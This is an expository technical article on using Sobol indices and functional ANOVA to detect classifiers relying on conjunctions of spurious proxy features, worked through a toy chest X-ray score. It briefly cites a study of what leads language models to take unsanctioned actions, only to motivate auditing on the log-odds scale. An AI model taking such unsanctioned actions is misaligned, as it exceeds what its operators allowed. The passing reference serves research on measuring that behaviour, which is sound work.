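# Using Sobol Indices to Detect Model Reliance on Spurious Feature Combinations

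## What are spurious conjunctions, and what do Sobol indices measure?

Sobol indices divide the variance of a model's output among its input features and sets of those features. They belong to sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output, and most people who use them work with simulations in engineering or the sciences. An auditor can also compute them for a trained classifier, because it too is a function from inputs to an output. One reason to do so is that a classifier may base a decision on several incidental features occurring together, a fault that simpler tests can miss because no single feature reveals it.

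### Shortcuts, cues and proxies

Reliance on spurious conjunctions is a kind of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. A common example is a classifier trained to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, so the network learns to rely on the water and labels a landbird in front of a lake as a waterbird.

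*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the birds to distinguish spurious correlations from shortcuts, which people often confuse. A spurious correlation exists in the data when a feature that is irrelevant to the task correlates with the label. A model takes a shortcut when it uses that correlation to make predictions. Data can contain many spurious correlations that a given model doesn't use. Relevance depends on the task, so water would be a good feature for a model that classifies habitats. The survey attributes shortcuts to training, which minimizes average error without specifying how the network should do so. Networks therefore tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one.

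Medical imaging has some of the best-documented cases. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is random guessing.) Another network identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either system. The researchers then built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Networks trained on these did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from a third.

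*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists more features that diagnostic models have exploited, including the make of an MRI scanner, chest drains, surgical skin markings and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds differences in image resolution.

An *intended cue* is a feature the model should use for its task, such as an opacity in the lung. A *proxy feature*, such as a scanner's noise pattern or a hospital's printed tag, correlates with the label or the intended cue in the data but is not a legitimate reason for the decision.

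### From several proxies to a conjunction

Research on shortcuts has mostly studied them one at a time. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real images contain several, and built the UrbanCars dataset to reflect this. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background, beside a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The researchers measured how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are. The drop when both are unusual need not equal the sum of the other two. *MiMu* (2025) planted background and watermark shortcuts in image data and found that a model trained with both usually performed between the models trained with only one, so adding a shortcut does not always make performance worse.

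A *spurious conjunction* is a set of proxy features whose joint presence changes the model's output. In the pure case, the output changes only when every feature in the set is present. A model could also use several proxies without a conjunction, by giving each its own small weight and adding them up. Testing each proxy separately would then reveal all of the model's reliance on them.

Features that occur together in the data can also be mistaken for a conjunction in the model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, studied MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and their reports, by attaching small linear classifiers to its intermediate layers. In one of their datasets, the X-rays from one make of scanner also carry an "R" in the corner. The team saw signs of a shortcut but could not tell whether the scanner's noise or the letter caused them.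 A network could learn a joint rule from proxies that occur together like this, but their co-occurrence does not show that it has, because a network that used only the letter would look much the same on that data.

A toy model makes the difference exact. Take an X-ray classifier with the score

$$f = c + x_1 x_2 x_3 .$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the lung shows an opacity and 0 otherwise. Each of the other three features is 1 if a mark of the scanner or hospital is present and 0 if it is absent: $x_1$ for the noise pattern of one make of scanner, $x_2$ for a letter in the corner, and $x_3$ for a hospital's tag. All four features are independent of one another in this example, though they would rarely be in real hospitals, as the scanner with its "R" shows. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ equals 1 only if all three marks are present, so a patient with clear lungs and all three marks gets the same score as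 a patient with an opacity and no marks.

### Testing one feature at a time

Suppose an auditor starts from a clean image without opacity or marks and adds each mark on its own. The score stays at 0 whether the auditor adds the scanner pattern, the letter or the tag. The auditor has now tested four of the eight combinations of marks, counting the clean image, and missed the only one that changes the score. With ten marks, the same procedure would cover 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

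Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show the problem with testing one factor at a time. If the possible inputs form a cube and the analysis starts at its centre, moving one factor at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points visited lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and in ten dimensions that sphere fills only about 0.25% of the cube. The procedure cannot detect interactions, which Saltelli and colleagues define as cases where changing two factors together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) reports that one-at-a-time testing is still the most common way to do sensitivity analysis, and notes that it fails even on price times quantity.

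The results are very different when the tests start from an image with all three marks. Removing any one mark then lowers the score by one point, so an auditor who added up the three effects would attribute three points to the marks when together they contribute only one. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and a clean image, though it seems a natural baseline, is the worst choice here.

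One could instead average over many real inputs, roughly as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. Their pipeline has a language model propose surface patterns as small true-or-false programs, keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, and edits each one out of texts that contain it. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by enough on average, the pattern counts as one the classifier relies on. This method improves on correlation alone. Of ten candidate patterns in a standard language-inference dataset, it confirmed nine for the classifier BERT and six for RoBERTa.

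Apply the same measurement to the X-ray score. Among images with the mark $x_1$, only a quarter also have the other two when each mark appears half the time. Removing $x_1$ costs a point on those and nothing on the rest, so the average drop is 0.25. An auditor would probably notice that. But the figure is a quarter of what the three marks do together, and the resulting list of three mildly suspicious features has no entry for the fact that they work only as a set. (It could have one if the language model happened to propose the combination as a single pattern.)

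Differences between subgroups can also cancel completely in the averages. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair when either attribute is checked alone, yet it rejects every black woman. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later evidence that common fairness algorithms often satisfy a fairness constraint for each attribute but still violate it substantially for combinations of attributes.

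*Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the same structure in its simplest form, $Y = W_1W_2$, where each factor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $W_1$ and $Y$ are statistically independent, even though flipping the sign of $W_1$ always flips the sign of $Y$. The X-ray score is a milder case because each mark, taken alone, still has some effect on the average score.

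### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) removes the choice of a baseline by averaging over all of them. The auditor first fixes an *audit distribution*, from which the inputs come, and for now its features are independent. Write $d$ for the number of features, $u$ for a set of them and $x_u$ for their values. The model then splits into one term for each set, with a constant for the empty set:

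$$f(x)=\sum_{u\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}} f_u(x_u).$$

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, state the recursion that produces the terms:

$$f_\varnothing=\mathbb{E}\big(f(x)\big),\qquad f_u(x_u)=\mathbb{E}\Big(f(x)-\sum_{v\subsetneq u} f_v(x_v)\,\Big|\,x_u\Big).$$

In words: hold the features in $u$ fixed, average the model over everything else, and subtract what the smaller sets have already accounted for. For a single feature this gives the *main effect*, $f_1=\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_1)-f_\varnothing$. For a pair it gives

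$$f_{12}=\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_1,x_2)-f_1-f_2-f_\varnothing .$$

A term for a set of $k$ features, with $k$ at least 2, is an *interaction of order $k$*.

Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features while the others stay fixed, so its overall mean is also zero. For the pair term $f_{12}$, averaging over $x_2$ leaves $\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_1)-f_1-f_\varnothing$, which is zero by the definition of $f_1$.

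This constraint makes the split unique. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) show in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* that without it, one can add a constant to $f_1$ and subtract it from $f_2$ without changing the sum. Worse, an interaction term can absorb main effects. When they fitted an unconstrained model to a function they had written themselves, part of each variable's individual effect appeared in the term for the pair. Such a method would be useless to an auditor looking for conjunctions, because the size of an "interaction" would depend on which of many equivalent splits the fit produced.

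The terms are also orthogonal, meaning that $\mathbb{E}(f_u f_v)=0$ for any two different sets. To see why, pick a feature that belongs to one set and not the other, say $j$ in $u$ but not in $v$. Average over $x_j$ first. The term $f_v$ does not depend on $x_j$ and stays put, while $f_u$ averages to zero, so the product does too. Independence enters at exactly this step: fixing the other features must leave the distribution of $x_j$ unchanged. (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that the argument fails for dependent features.) With all cross terms gone, the variances simply add up. Writing $\sigma_u^2$ for the variance of $f_u$,

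$$\sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}\big(f(x)\big)=\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\sigma_u^2 .$$

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for a class of statistical estimators, and Ilya Sobol arrived at it in 1969 while working on numerical integration. Sobol's 1993 paper is the usual reference for the indices. Giles Hooker added superset importance in 2004.

### The indices

The *Sobol index of a set* is the share of the output variance that belongs to the set's own term:

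$$S_u=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

These shares sum to 1 over all non-empty sets. Lu and colleagues call them Sobol indices, but Hoyt and Owen use "Sobol' indices" for the next two quantities, so the meaning of a quoted figure depends on which paper it comes from.

The *closed index* adds up the Sobol indices of a set and all its subsets:

$$\underline{S}_u=\sum_{v\subseteq u}S_v=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_u)\big)}{\sigma^2}.$$

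It is the share of the variance that someone could predict from the features in $u$ alone.

The *total index* takes in every set that has at least one feature in common with $u$:

$$\overline{S}_u=\sum_{v\cap u\neq\varnothing}S_v=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2\Big).$$

In the second expression, $x'$ is a copy of $x$ in which the features in $u$ have new, independently drawn values. For a single feature, this is again a one-at-a-time test, but this version works because it starts from every point of the audit distribution instead of one baseline, and it squares the changes so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel. In Gao and Zhao's example, $W_1$ has a Sobol index of 0 and a total index of 1.

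*Superset importance* looks upward from the set. It is the summed variance of every term whose set contains all of $u$:

$$\Upsilon_u^2=\sum_{v\supseteq u}\sigma_v^2 .$$

The total index of a pair is large if either feature matters for any reason. Superset importance of a pair is above zero only if the model uses the two features jointly, with or without others, so it is the more specific signal of a conjunction. It is a variance, and dividing it by $\sigma^2$ gives a share.

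Finally, the *mean dimension* condenses everything into one number, the average size of a set when each set counts in proportion to its share of the variance:

$$\nu(f)=\sum_{u}|u|\,S_u=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\overline{S}_{j}.$$

*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the mean dimension as the expected number of features in a randomly drawn set, where each set's probability is its share of the variance. It equals 1 for a model that only adds up separate contributions and $d$ for a model that is a single interaction of all its features. The mean dimension also equals the sum of the total indices, because a set of three features counts toward three of them, so $d$ total indices can replace a sum over $2^d-1$ sets.

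### The X-ray classifier in numbers

Suppose each of the four features is present half the time; other prevalences would divide the variance differently. The opacity $c$ has variance $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.25$ and does not interact with the other features, so this is its total contribution to the variance.

For the marks, write $x_i=\tfrac12+z_i$, where $z_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ with equal chance. Multiplying out gives

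$$x_1x_2x_3=\tfrac18+\tfrac14(z_1+z_2+z_3)+\tfrac12(z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3)+z_1z_2z_3 .$$

The terms after the constant are the functional ANOVA terms: three main effects, three interactions of order 2 and one of order 3. Each of the seven takes only the values $+\tfrac18$ and $-\tfrac18$, so each has variance $\tfrac1{64}$. On an image with all three marks, all seven equal $+\tfrac18$ and, together with the constant $\tfrac18$, sum to 1. On any other image, the eight terms sum to 0.

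The total variance is therefore $\tfrac14+\tfrac7{64}=\tfrac{23}{64}$, or about 0.359. The indices follow by counting sets:

| Set | Sobol index | Closed index | Total index | Superset importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 0.250 |
| $x_1$ | 4.3% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 0.063 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 4.3% | 13.0% | 26.1% | 0.031 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 4.3% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 0.016 |

In the last row, the triple's own index is about 4.3%, the same as that of a single mark, even though the model contains a rule about three marks and no rule about fewer. This happens because the recursion subtracts the effects of smaller sets first. Knowing that $x_1$ is present raises the expected score by 0.125, from 0.625 to 0.75, and that increase is credited to $x_1$ before the pairs are considered. The triple's index therefore measures only the variation that no smaller set could predict.

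The closed index of the triple adds up the Sobol indices of all the proxy sets, which together account for about 30.4% of the variance. The intended cue accounts for the rest. The total index of $x_1$ is about 17.4%, four times its own Sobol index, and the difference comes from its interactions with the other marks. One can check the total index by redrawing $x_1$ at random. Its value changes half the time, and this affects the score only on the quarter of images with both other marks. The score therefore changes by 1 with probability $\tfrac18$. Half the mean squared change is $\tfrac1{16}$, which is 17.4% when divided by the total variance of $\tfrac{23}{64}$.

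The mean dimension is $\tfrac{28}{23}$, or about 1.22, similar to that of a nearly additive model. Most of the variance comes from $c$, which acts alone and pulls the average towards 1. Without $c$, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ would have a mean dimension of about 1.71.

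## How does a conjunction of features show up in the indices?

In the toy X-ray classifier, only a seventh of the variance of the three-mark rule comes from the interaction of all three marks. That fraction depends on how common the marks are. If they become rarer, the same rule looks like a nearly pure three-way interaction, and if they become more common, it looks like a sum of three separate effects. A search for high-order interactions can therefore miss a conjunction of common features.

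### The variance of an AND

An AND of $k$ features equals 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise, so it is simply their product. Let the features be independent, each present with probability $p$. Writing each one as its mean plus a deviation, $x_i=p+(x_i-p)$, and multiplying out gives one term for each set $u$:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}x_i=\sum_{u\subseteq\{1,\dots,k\}}p^{\,k-|u|}\prod_{i\in u}(x_i-p).$$

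Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features, so these are the functional ANOVA terms. Each deviation has variance $p(1-p)$, and because the deviations are independent with mean zero, the variance of their product is the product of their variances. A term of order $s$ therefore has variance

$$p^{2(k-s)}\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^s=p^k\cdot p^{\,k-s}(1-p)^s .$$

The AND is true with probability $p^k$, so its total variance is $p^k(1-p^k)$. There are $\binom{k}{s}$ terms of order $s$, and together their share of the total is

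$$\frac{\binom{k}{s}\,p^{\,k-s}(1-p)^s}{1-p^k}.$$

This is a binomial distribution conditioned on being non-zero. The numerator is the probability that a random input lacks exactly $s$ of the $k$ features, and the denominator is the probability that it lacks at least one. So the share of variance at order $s$ is the probability that exactly $s$ features are missing, given that the conjunction fails.

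Owen (2003), in *The Dimension Distribution and Quadrature Test Functions*, introduced the term "dimension distribution" for the way a function's variance spreads over the orders, and noted that products of one-variable functions have particularly simple ones. The mean here is $k(1-p)/(1-p^k)$, which agrees with the formula that Hoyt and Owen give for the mean dimension of any such product. For three features:

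| Prevalence $p$ | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.11 |

At $p=0.9$, an image that fails the rule usually lacks only one mark, so the output nearly equals 1 minus the number of missing marks, which is an additive function. At $p=0.1$, a typical image lacks all three marks, and adding one or two of them doesn't change the output.

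The same reading applies to each set of features when the prevalences differ. A set's Sobol index is the chance that exactly its members are missing, given that the conjunction fails. If half the images show the scanner's noise pattern, nine in ten carry the letter and one in ten carries the hospital's tag, then the total indices for the AND are about 94% for the tag, 52% for the noise pattern and 10% for the letter, even though the three marks have identical roles in the rule. An auditor who ranked the marks by total index might well drop the letter from the list, although the rule never applies without it.

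Longer conjunctions are harder to recognise because their variance is divided among more terms. With $p=0.5$, all $2^k-1$ terms of an AND of $k$ features have equal variance. An AND of ten features therefore has 1,023 terms, each with about 0.1% of the variance, and the ten-way interaction is no larger than any other term.

### Parity

Parity, or XOR, which equals 1 if an odd number of features is present, does behave like a textbook high-order interaction. When $p=0.5$, all its variance lies at order $k$, just as all the variance of Gao and Zhao's $W_1W_2$ lies at order 2.

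Parity is, up to a constant and a change of scale, a product of factors that are each $+1$ or $-1$. At $p=0.5$ these factors have mean zero, which is necessary for their product to be a pure interaction. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states this condition for pairs, where a product $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction only if the two variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. A mark that is either 0 or 1 has a mean above zero unless it never occurs, so an AND always has main effects.

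Parity's variance is entirely at the highest order only when each feature is present with probability 0.5. For three features at $p=0.1$, the shares at orders 1, 2 and 3 are about 60%, 34% and 6%, and they are the same at $p=0.9$. When features are rare, the AND is therefore much more "high-order" than parity.

Geneticists have had much the same dispute about epistasis, the interaction between genes. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* reports that most genetic variance appears additive across a range of species. This could be because genes rarely interact, or because they do interact but most variants are either very rare or very common, which moves the variance into main effects. The paper's models support the second explanation. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* likewise distinguishes epistatic variance,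 which depends on how frequent the variants are, from the action of the genes, which does not.

In that debate, rarity shifts variance to the main effects, but for an AND it shifts variance to the highest-order interaction, because the factors being multiplied are different. The interaction model in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) uses factors that take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and their mean moves away from zero as a variant becomes rare, as it does for parity. The factors of an AND are 0 or 1, and their mean shrinks relative to their spread as a mark becomes rare.

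Huang and Mackay also showed that variance estimates depend heavily on which effects are fitted first. The usual method fits additive effects first and attributes only the remaining variance to interactions. Using height data from 5,497 people, they instead paired genetic variants at random and fitted the products of the pairs first. The estimated variance from these arbitrary interactions was higher than the usual additive estimate. Huang and Mackay concluded that researchers should not use variance components to infer how genes act.

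Functional ANOVA also assigns variance to main effects before interactions, so a large main effect is no evidence that a classifier treats its proxies separately. But an auditor has an advantage over a geneticist studying a natural population, because the auditor can choose the audit distribution and run the classifier on any combination of marks.

### Rare conjunctions

If each mark instead appears in one X-ray in ten, and the opacity still appears in half of all X-rays, all three marks occur together in one X-ray in 1,000. The score rises by one point on those X-rays. The variance of the AND is $0.001\times0.999$, or about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the opacity. The AND therefore accounts for about 0.4% of the output variance, and the three-way interaction for about 0.3%.

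An auditor could easily mistake a figure like that for noise. A harmless feature that is present half the time and moves the score by only 0.06 would account for just as much variance, because a change contributes roughly its square multiplied by the fraction of inputs it affects. But a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would still have about 100 patients with the wrong score.

Other rare events behave similarly. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, analyse a function that equals 1 only when the sum of $d$ uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds $d-1$, which happens with probability $1/d!$. As $d$ grows, its mean dimension approaches $d-2$. Rarity thus makes a conjunction harder for an auditor to detect, because it shrinks the total share and moves what remains into interactions of many features. The auditor also needs more samples, since at $p=0.1$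 only one random image in 1,000 contains the whole conjunction.

The auditor can address this by analysing only the subgroup of images with clear lungs. The opacity then no longer varies, so the marks account for all the variance, 73% of it in the three-way interaction. This works well when the auditor can identify the intended cue and hold it fixed. It also requires the opacity to be independent of the marks.

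Selecting on the output is riskier. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) distinguishes two ways to study a rare or critical range of outputs. Target analysis identifies which inputs affect whether the output falls in that range. Conditional analysis uses only cases inside the range. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, illustrate target analysis with a river behind a dyke, where the question changes from what influences the water level to what influences whether a flood occurs.

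For the X-ray classifier, a target analysis of scores above 1.5 works very well because only an image with an opacity and all three marks scores that high. Each mark's total index rises from 0.36% for the raw score to about 90% for this event. But the auditor has to pick the right event. For scores above 0.5, which any opacity produces, each mark's total index is about 0.18%, lower than for the raw score. Also, none of the patients with clear lungs whom the rule mislabels score above 1.5.

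Conditional analysis has a different problem, because restricting the output also restricts the inputs, as Il Idrissi and colleagues note. Among X-rays with a score of at least 1, every image with clear lungs must have all three marks. This makes the features dependent, so the variances of the terms no longer sum to the variance of the output.

In reliability engineering, *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) computes the indices of a rare event from an existing sample of failures, with almost no further computation. Its estimators suit low-order indices for any number of inputs, but total indices only when there are few inputs. The method is therefore not well suited to rare conjunctions, because their main effects are small.

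The auditor can also raise the prevalence of the proxies, for example by pasting marks onto images. At $p=0.5$, the rule's share of the output variance rises from 0.4% to 30.4%. It peaks at 50% when $p$ is about 0.79, where the conjunction is true half the time, but main effects then make up 78% of the rule's variance. The variance of the three-way term is $\big(p(1-p)\big)^3$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. A prevalence near 0.79 is therefore better for detecting that the marks affect the output, and 0.5 is better for detecting that they interact.

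Some methods for language models make this change implicitly. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) replace words in a text with a mask and expand the model's output in parity functions. The expansion gives every pattern of masked and unmasked words equal weight, so each word is in effect present half the time, however rare it is in ordinary text. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that a parity expansion coincides with functional ANOVA only when the features are independent and each is present half the time, which is rarely true of real data.

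Raising the prevalence is a legitimate way to find a conjunction, but the resulting percentages describe only the artificial images. To convey the harm, an auditor should report the size of the change and how often the full combination occurs in practice. Here, the change is one point and the combination occurs in one X-ray per 1,000.

### Scores, probabilities and decisions

The additive score $x_1+x_2+x_3$ has three main effects and no interactions. If a hospital acts only on scores above 2.5, it acts only when all three marks are present, so the decision is an AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it would act when any mark is present, so the decision would be an OR. Whether the model contains a conjunction therefore depends on which output the auditor examines.

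Probabilities lie between these extremes. Many classifiers compute a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, and convert it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Take a logit that starts at $-10$ and gains 4 for each mark. With no marks the probability is practically zero, and with one, two and three marks it is 0.2%, 12% and 88%. A decision at the 50% threshold is again an AND. With each mark present half the time, the variance divides as follows:

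| Audited output | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability | 59.8% | 34.6% | 5.6% |
| Decision | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

Attributions to single features also change with the output scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that, for an additive model, a feature's attribution does not depend on the other features' values when the output is the log-odds, but does when the output is the probability or the binary decision.

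The effect of a threshold grows with the number of features. Hoyt and Owen study weighted sums of independent Gaussian features in their work on ridge functions. The sum itself has a mean dimension of 1. Cutting it at its midpoint raises the mean dimension to

$$\nu=\frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\arcsin|\theta_j| ,$$

where $\theta_j$ are the weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. With equal weights this grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and for 100 features it is about 6.4. A function with a kink instead of a jump, which stays at zero up to the midpoint and then rises in a straight line, behaves very differently. Its mean dimension cannot exceed 2.933 for any number of features, and Hoyt and Owen computed about 1.47 with more than 100 million of them. Their bound for continuous functions depends on the steepest slope, which suggests that a sharp probability curve could come close to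 a threshold in practice.

An event's rarity also affects the indices. When Il Idrissi and colleagues thresholded the sum of three Gaussian variables at different levels, the three-way index increased as the resulting event became very rare or almost certain, even though the sum itself contains no interactions.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Hoyt and Owen (2020) estimated the mean dimension of a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 pixels as its features, both before and after softmax. Softmax is the final step, which exponentiates the ten scores and scales them to sum to 1. Before softmax, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92 for every digit and every way of sampling the pixels. After softmax, the estimates ranged from about 2.8 to 36, apart from two impossible values above 784, both for the digit 1 on random pixels, where the output hardly varied. Hoyt and Owen say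 the increase occurs because exponentials turn sums into products. Most of the interaction in the probabilities therefore came from softmax, but an auditor who saw only the probabilities could easily attribute it to the learned features.

This is a possible reason to always audit the logit, and *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, gives another. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the rate by five. The odds scale is attractive when the bad outcome is rare because it counts a rise from 1% to 2% about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%.

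However, the logit also magnifies unimportant differences. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested both scales on six decision models with planted AND and OR rules. For each input, the test ran the model on all 32 combinations of the five words with the highest individual attributions. It recovered every AND rule on the probability scale, for a score of 1.000, compared with 0.911 on the log-odds scale. An AND rule keeps the probability near zero until both words are present. Log-odds approach minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the method has to clip them, which adds noise. Log-odds worked better for the OR rules, because one word already pushes the probability close to 1, leaving little room for the second to raise it.

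The auditor should choose which output to analyse based on the concern. If the concern is which patients a hospital flags, the auditor should analyse the decision at the threshold in use. If doctors read the probability itself, the auditor should analyse that. The logit is better for learning which features the network combines internally, because an interaction there cannot come from the sigmoid that converts the logit to a probability.

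Computing the indices for both the logit and the decision is useful because the conjunction may appear only in the decision. In that case, each proxy has its own effect on the logit, which one-at-a-time tests on the logit will find. Removing any one proxy's weight would also break the conjunction, at least at that threshold.

A decision can hide proxies too. For a yes-or-no output, a feature's total index is

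$$\overline{S}_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{yes}\mid x_{-j})\,\Pr(\text{no}\mid x_{-j})\big]}{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features and $\mu$ is the overall chance of a yes. (Summing it over the features gives Hoyt and Owen's formula for the mean dimension of such an output.) Inputs contribute only if a change in feature $j$ can flip the answer. A mark that brings thousands of patients to just below the threshold has an index of zero, and becomes visible only when the hospital lowers the threshold.

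### Direction and feature values

Variance involves squaring, so a Sobol index doesn't show whether an interaction raises or lowers the score. Changing the X-ray score from $c+x_1x_2x_3$ to $c-x_1x_2x_3$ leaves all its indices the same, though a hospital would want to know which one the model uses. With the plus sign, the marks make healthy patients look ill, and with the minus sign, they cancel the evidence of an opacity.

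The indices also do not show which feature values trigger the rule. When each mark is present half the time, the rule "noise pattern and letter but no tag" has the same indices as the rule that requires all three marks, as do the other six rules that each pick out one of the eight combinations.

Even AND and OR can be indistinguishable. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, write both in terms of a centred XOR, which I denote here by $\oplus$ and which takes the values $+1$ and $-1$:

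$$\begin{aligned}
x_1\ \text{AND}\ x_2&=\tfrac14+\tfrac12(x_1-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12(x_2-\tfrac12)-\tfrac14(x_1\oplus x_2),\\
x_1\ \text{OR}\ x_2&=\tfrac34+\tfrac12(x_1-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12(x_2-\tfrac12)+\tfrac14(x_1\oplus x_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The two rules have identical main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign, so each of the three terms has a Sobol index of one third in both rules. At other prevalences, an OR of features with prevalence $p$ has the same indices as an AND of features with prevalence $1-p$. A result of 90% main effects and 10% pair interactions could therefore come from a rule that requires all of three very common marks, or from one that requires at least one of three rare marks.

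The functional ANOVA terms do have signs, as do local scores for individual inputs. In the planted-rule test, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* uses the sign of the pairwise interaction to tell AND rules from OR rules. The interaction is positive for an AND, which requires both words, and negative for an OR, where either word is enough.

That sign shows whether the pair's joint effect is above or below the sum of the two separate effects, not which way the pair pushes the output. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example of "bad" and "awful" in a review. Together the words lower the sentiment score, but their interaction can be positive because the drop is smaller than the sum of the two separate drops.

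Once an auditor suspects a particular set of marks, it is easier to look at the outputs directly. Three marks have eight combinations, and the average scores for these show which combination changes the score and whether it raises or lowers it. For the X-ray classifier, with an opacity in half the images, the average is 1.5 when all three marks are present and 0.5 for each of the other seven combinations.

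## How can the indices separate proxy features from intended cues?

An auditor cannot tell from Sobol indices which features are spurious. In the score $c+x_1x_2x_3$, $c$ accounts for about 70% of the variance whether it represents a lung opacity or a sticker on the X-ray machine. The auditor therefore has to label each feature as an intended cue or a proxy before computing the indices.

Whether to label a feature a proxy or an intended cue is sometimes debatable. Smoking status correlates with sex, but it also has well-established effects on health, so a life insurer that isn't allowed to price by sex still has a good reason to use it. Two auditors who label it differently will get different results from the same model.

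### Three shares of the variance

Let $C$ be the set of intended cues and $P$ the set of proxies, and suppose that together they contain all the features. Every functional ANOVA term then depends only on cues, only on proxies, or on some of each, so the variance has three parts:

$$1=\underline{S}_C+\underline{S}_P+S_{\text{mixed}} .$$

The auditor only has to estimate the two closed indices, because the mixed share is the remaining variance. This works for any number of features, since the auditor can treat each group as a single variable. The two groups must be independent of each other, but the features within a group can be correlated.

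The total index of the proxies, $1-\underline{S}_C$, is also useful because it is zero only if the proxies have no effect on the output anywhere in the audit distribution.

To see what the mixed share adds, change the X-ray classifier so that the marks can override a clear lung:

$$f=c+(1-c)\,x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The score is 1 for any image with an opacity. If there is no opacity, it is 1 when all three marks are present and 0 otherwise. Let each feature again be present half the time, and write $g$ for the product $x_1x_2x_3$, which has mean $\tfrac18$ and variance $\tfrac7{64}$. Averaging over the marks, and then over the opacity, gives

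$$\mathbb{E}(f\mid c)=\tfrac18+\tfrac78c,\qquad \mathbb{E}(f\mid x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12g .$$

These have variances $\tfrac{49}{256}$ and $\tfrac{7}{256}$. The score equals 1 with probability $\tfrac9{16}$, so its total variance is $\tfrac9{16}\cdot\tfrac7{16}=\tfrac{63}{256}$, which leaves $\tfrac7{256}$ for the mixed part. The opacity alone therefore accounts for $\tfrac79$ of the variance, the marks alone for $\tfrac19$, and the mixed part for the remaining $\tfrac19$.

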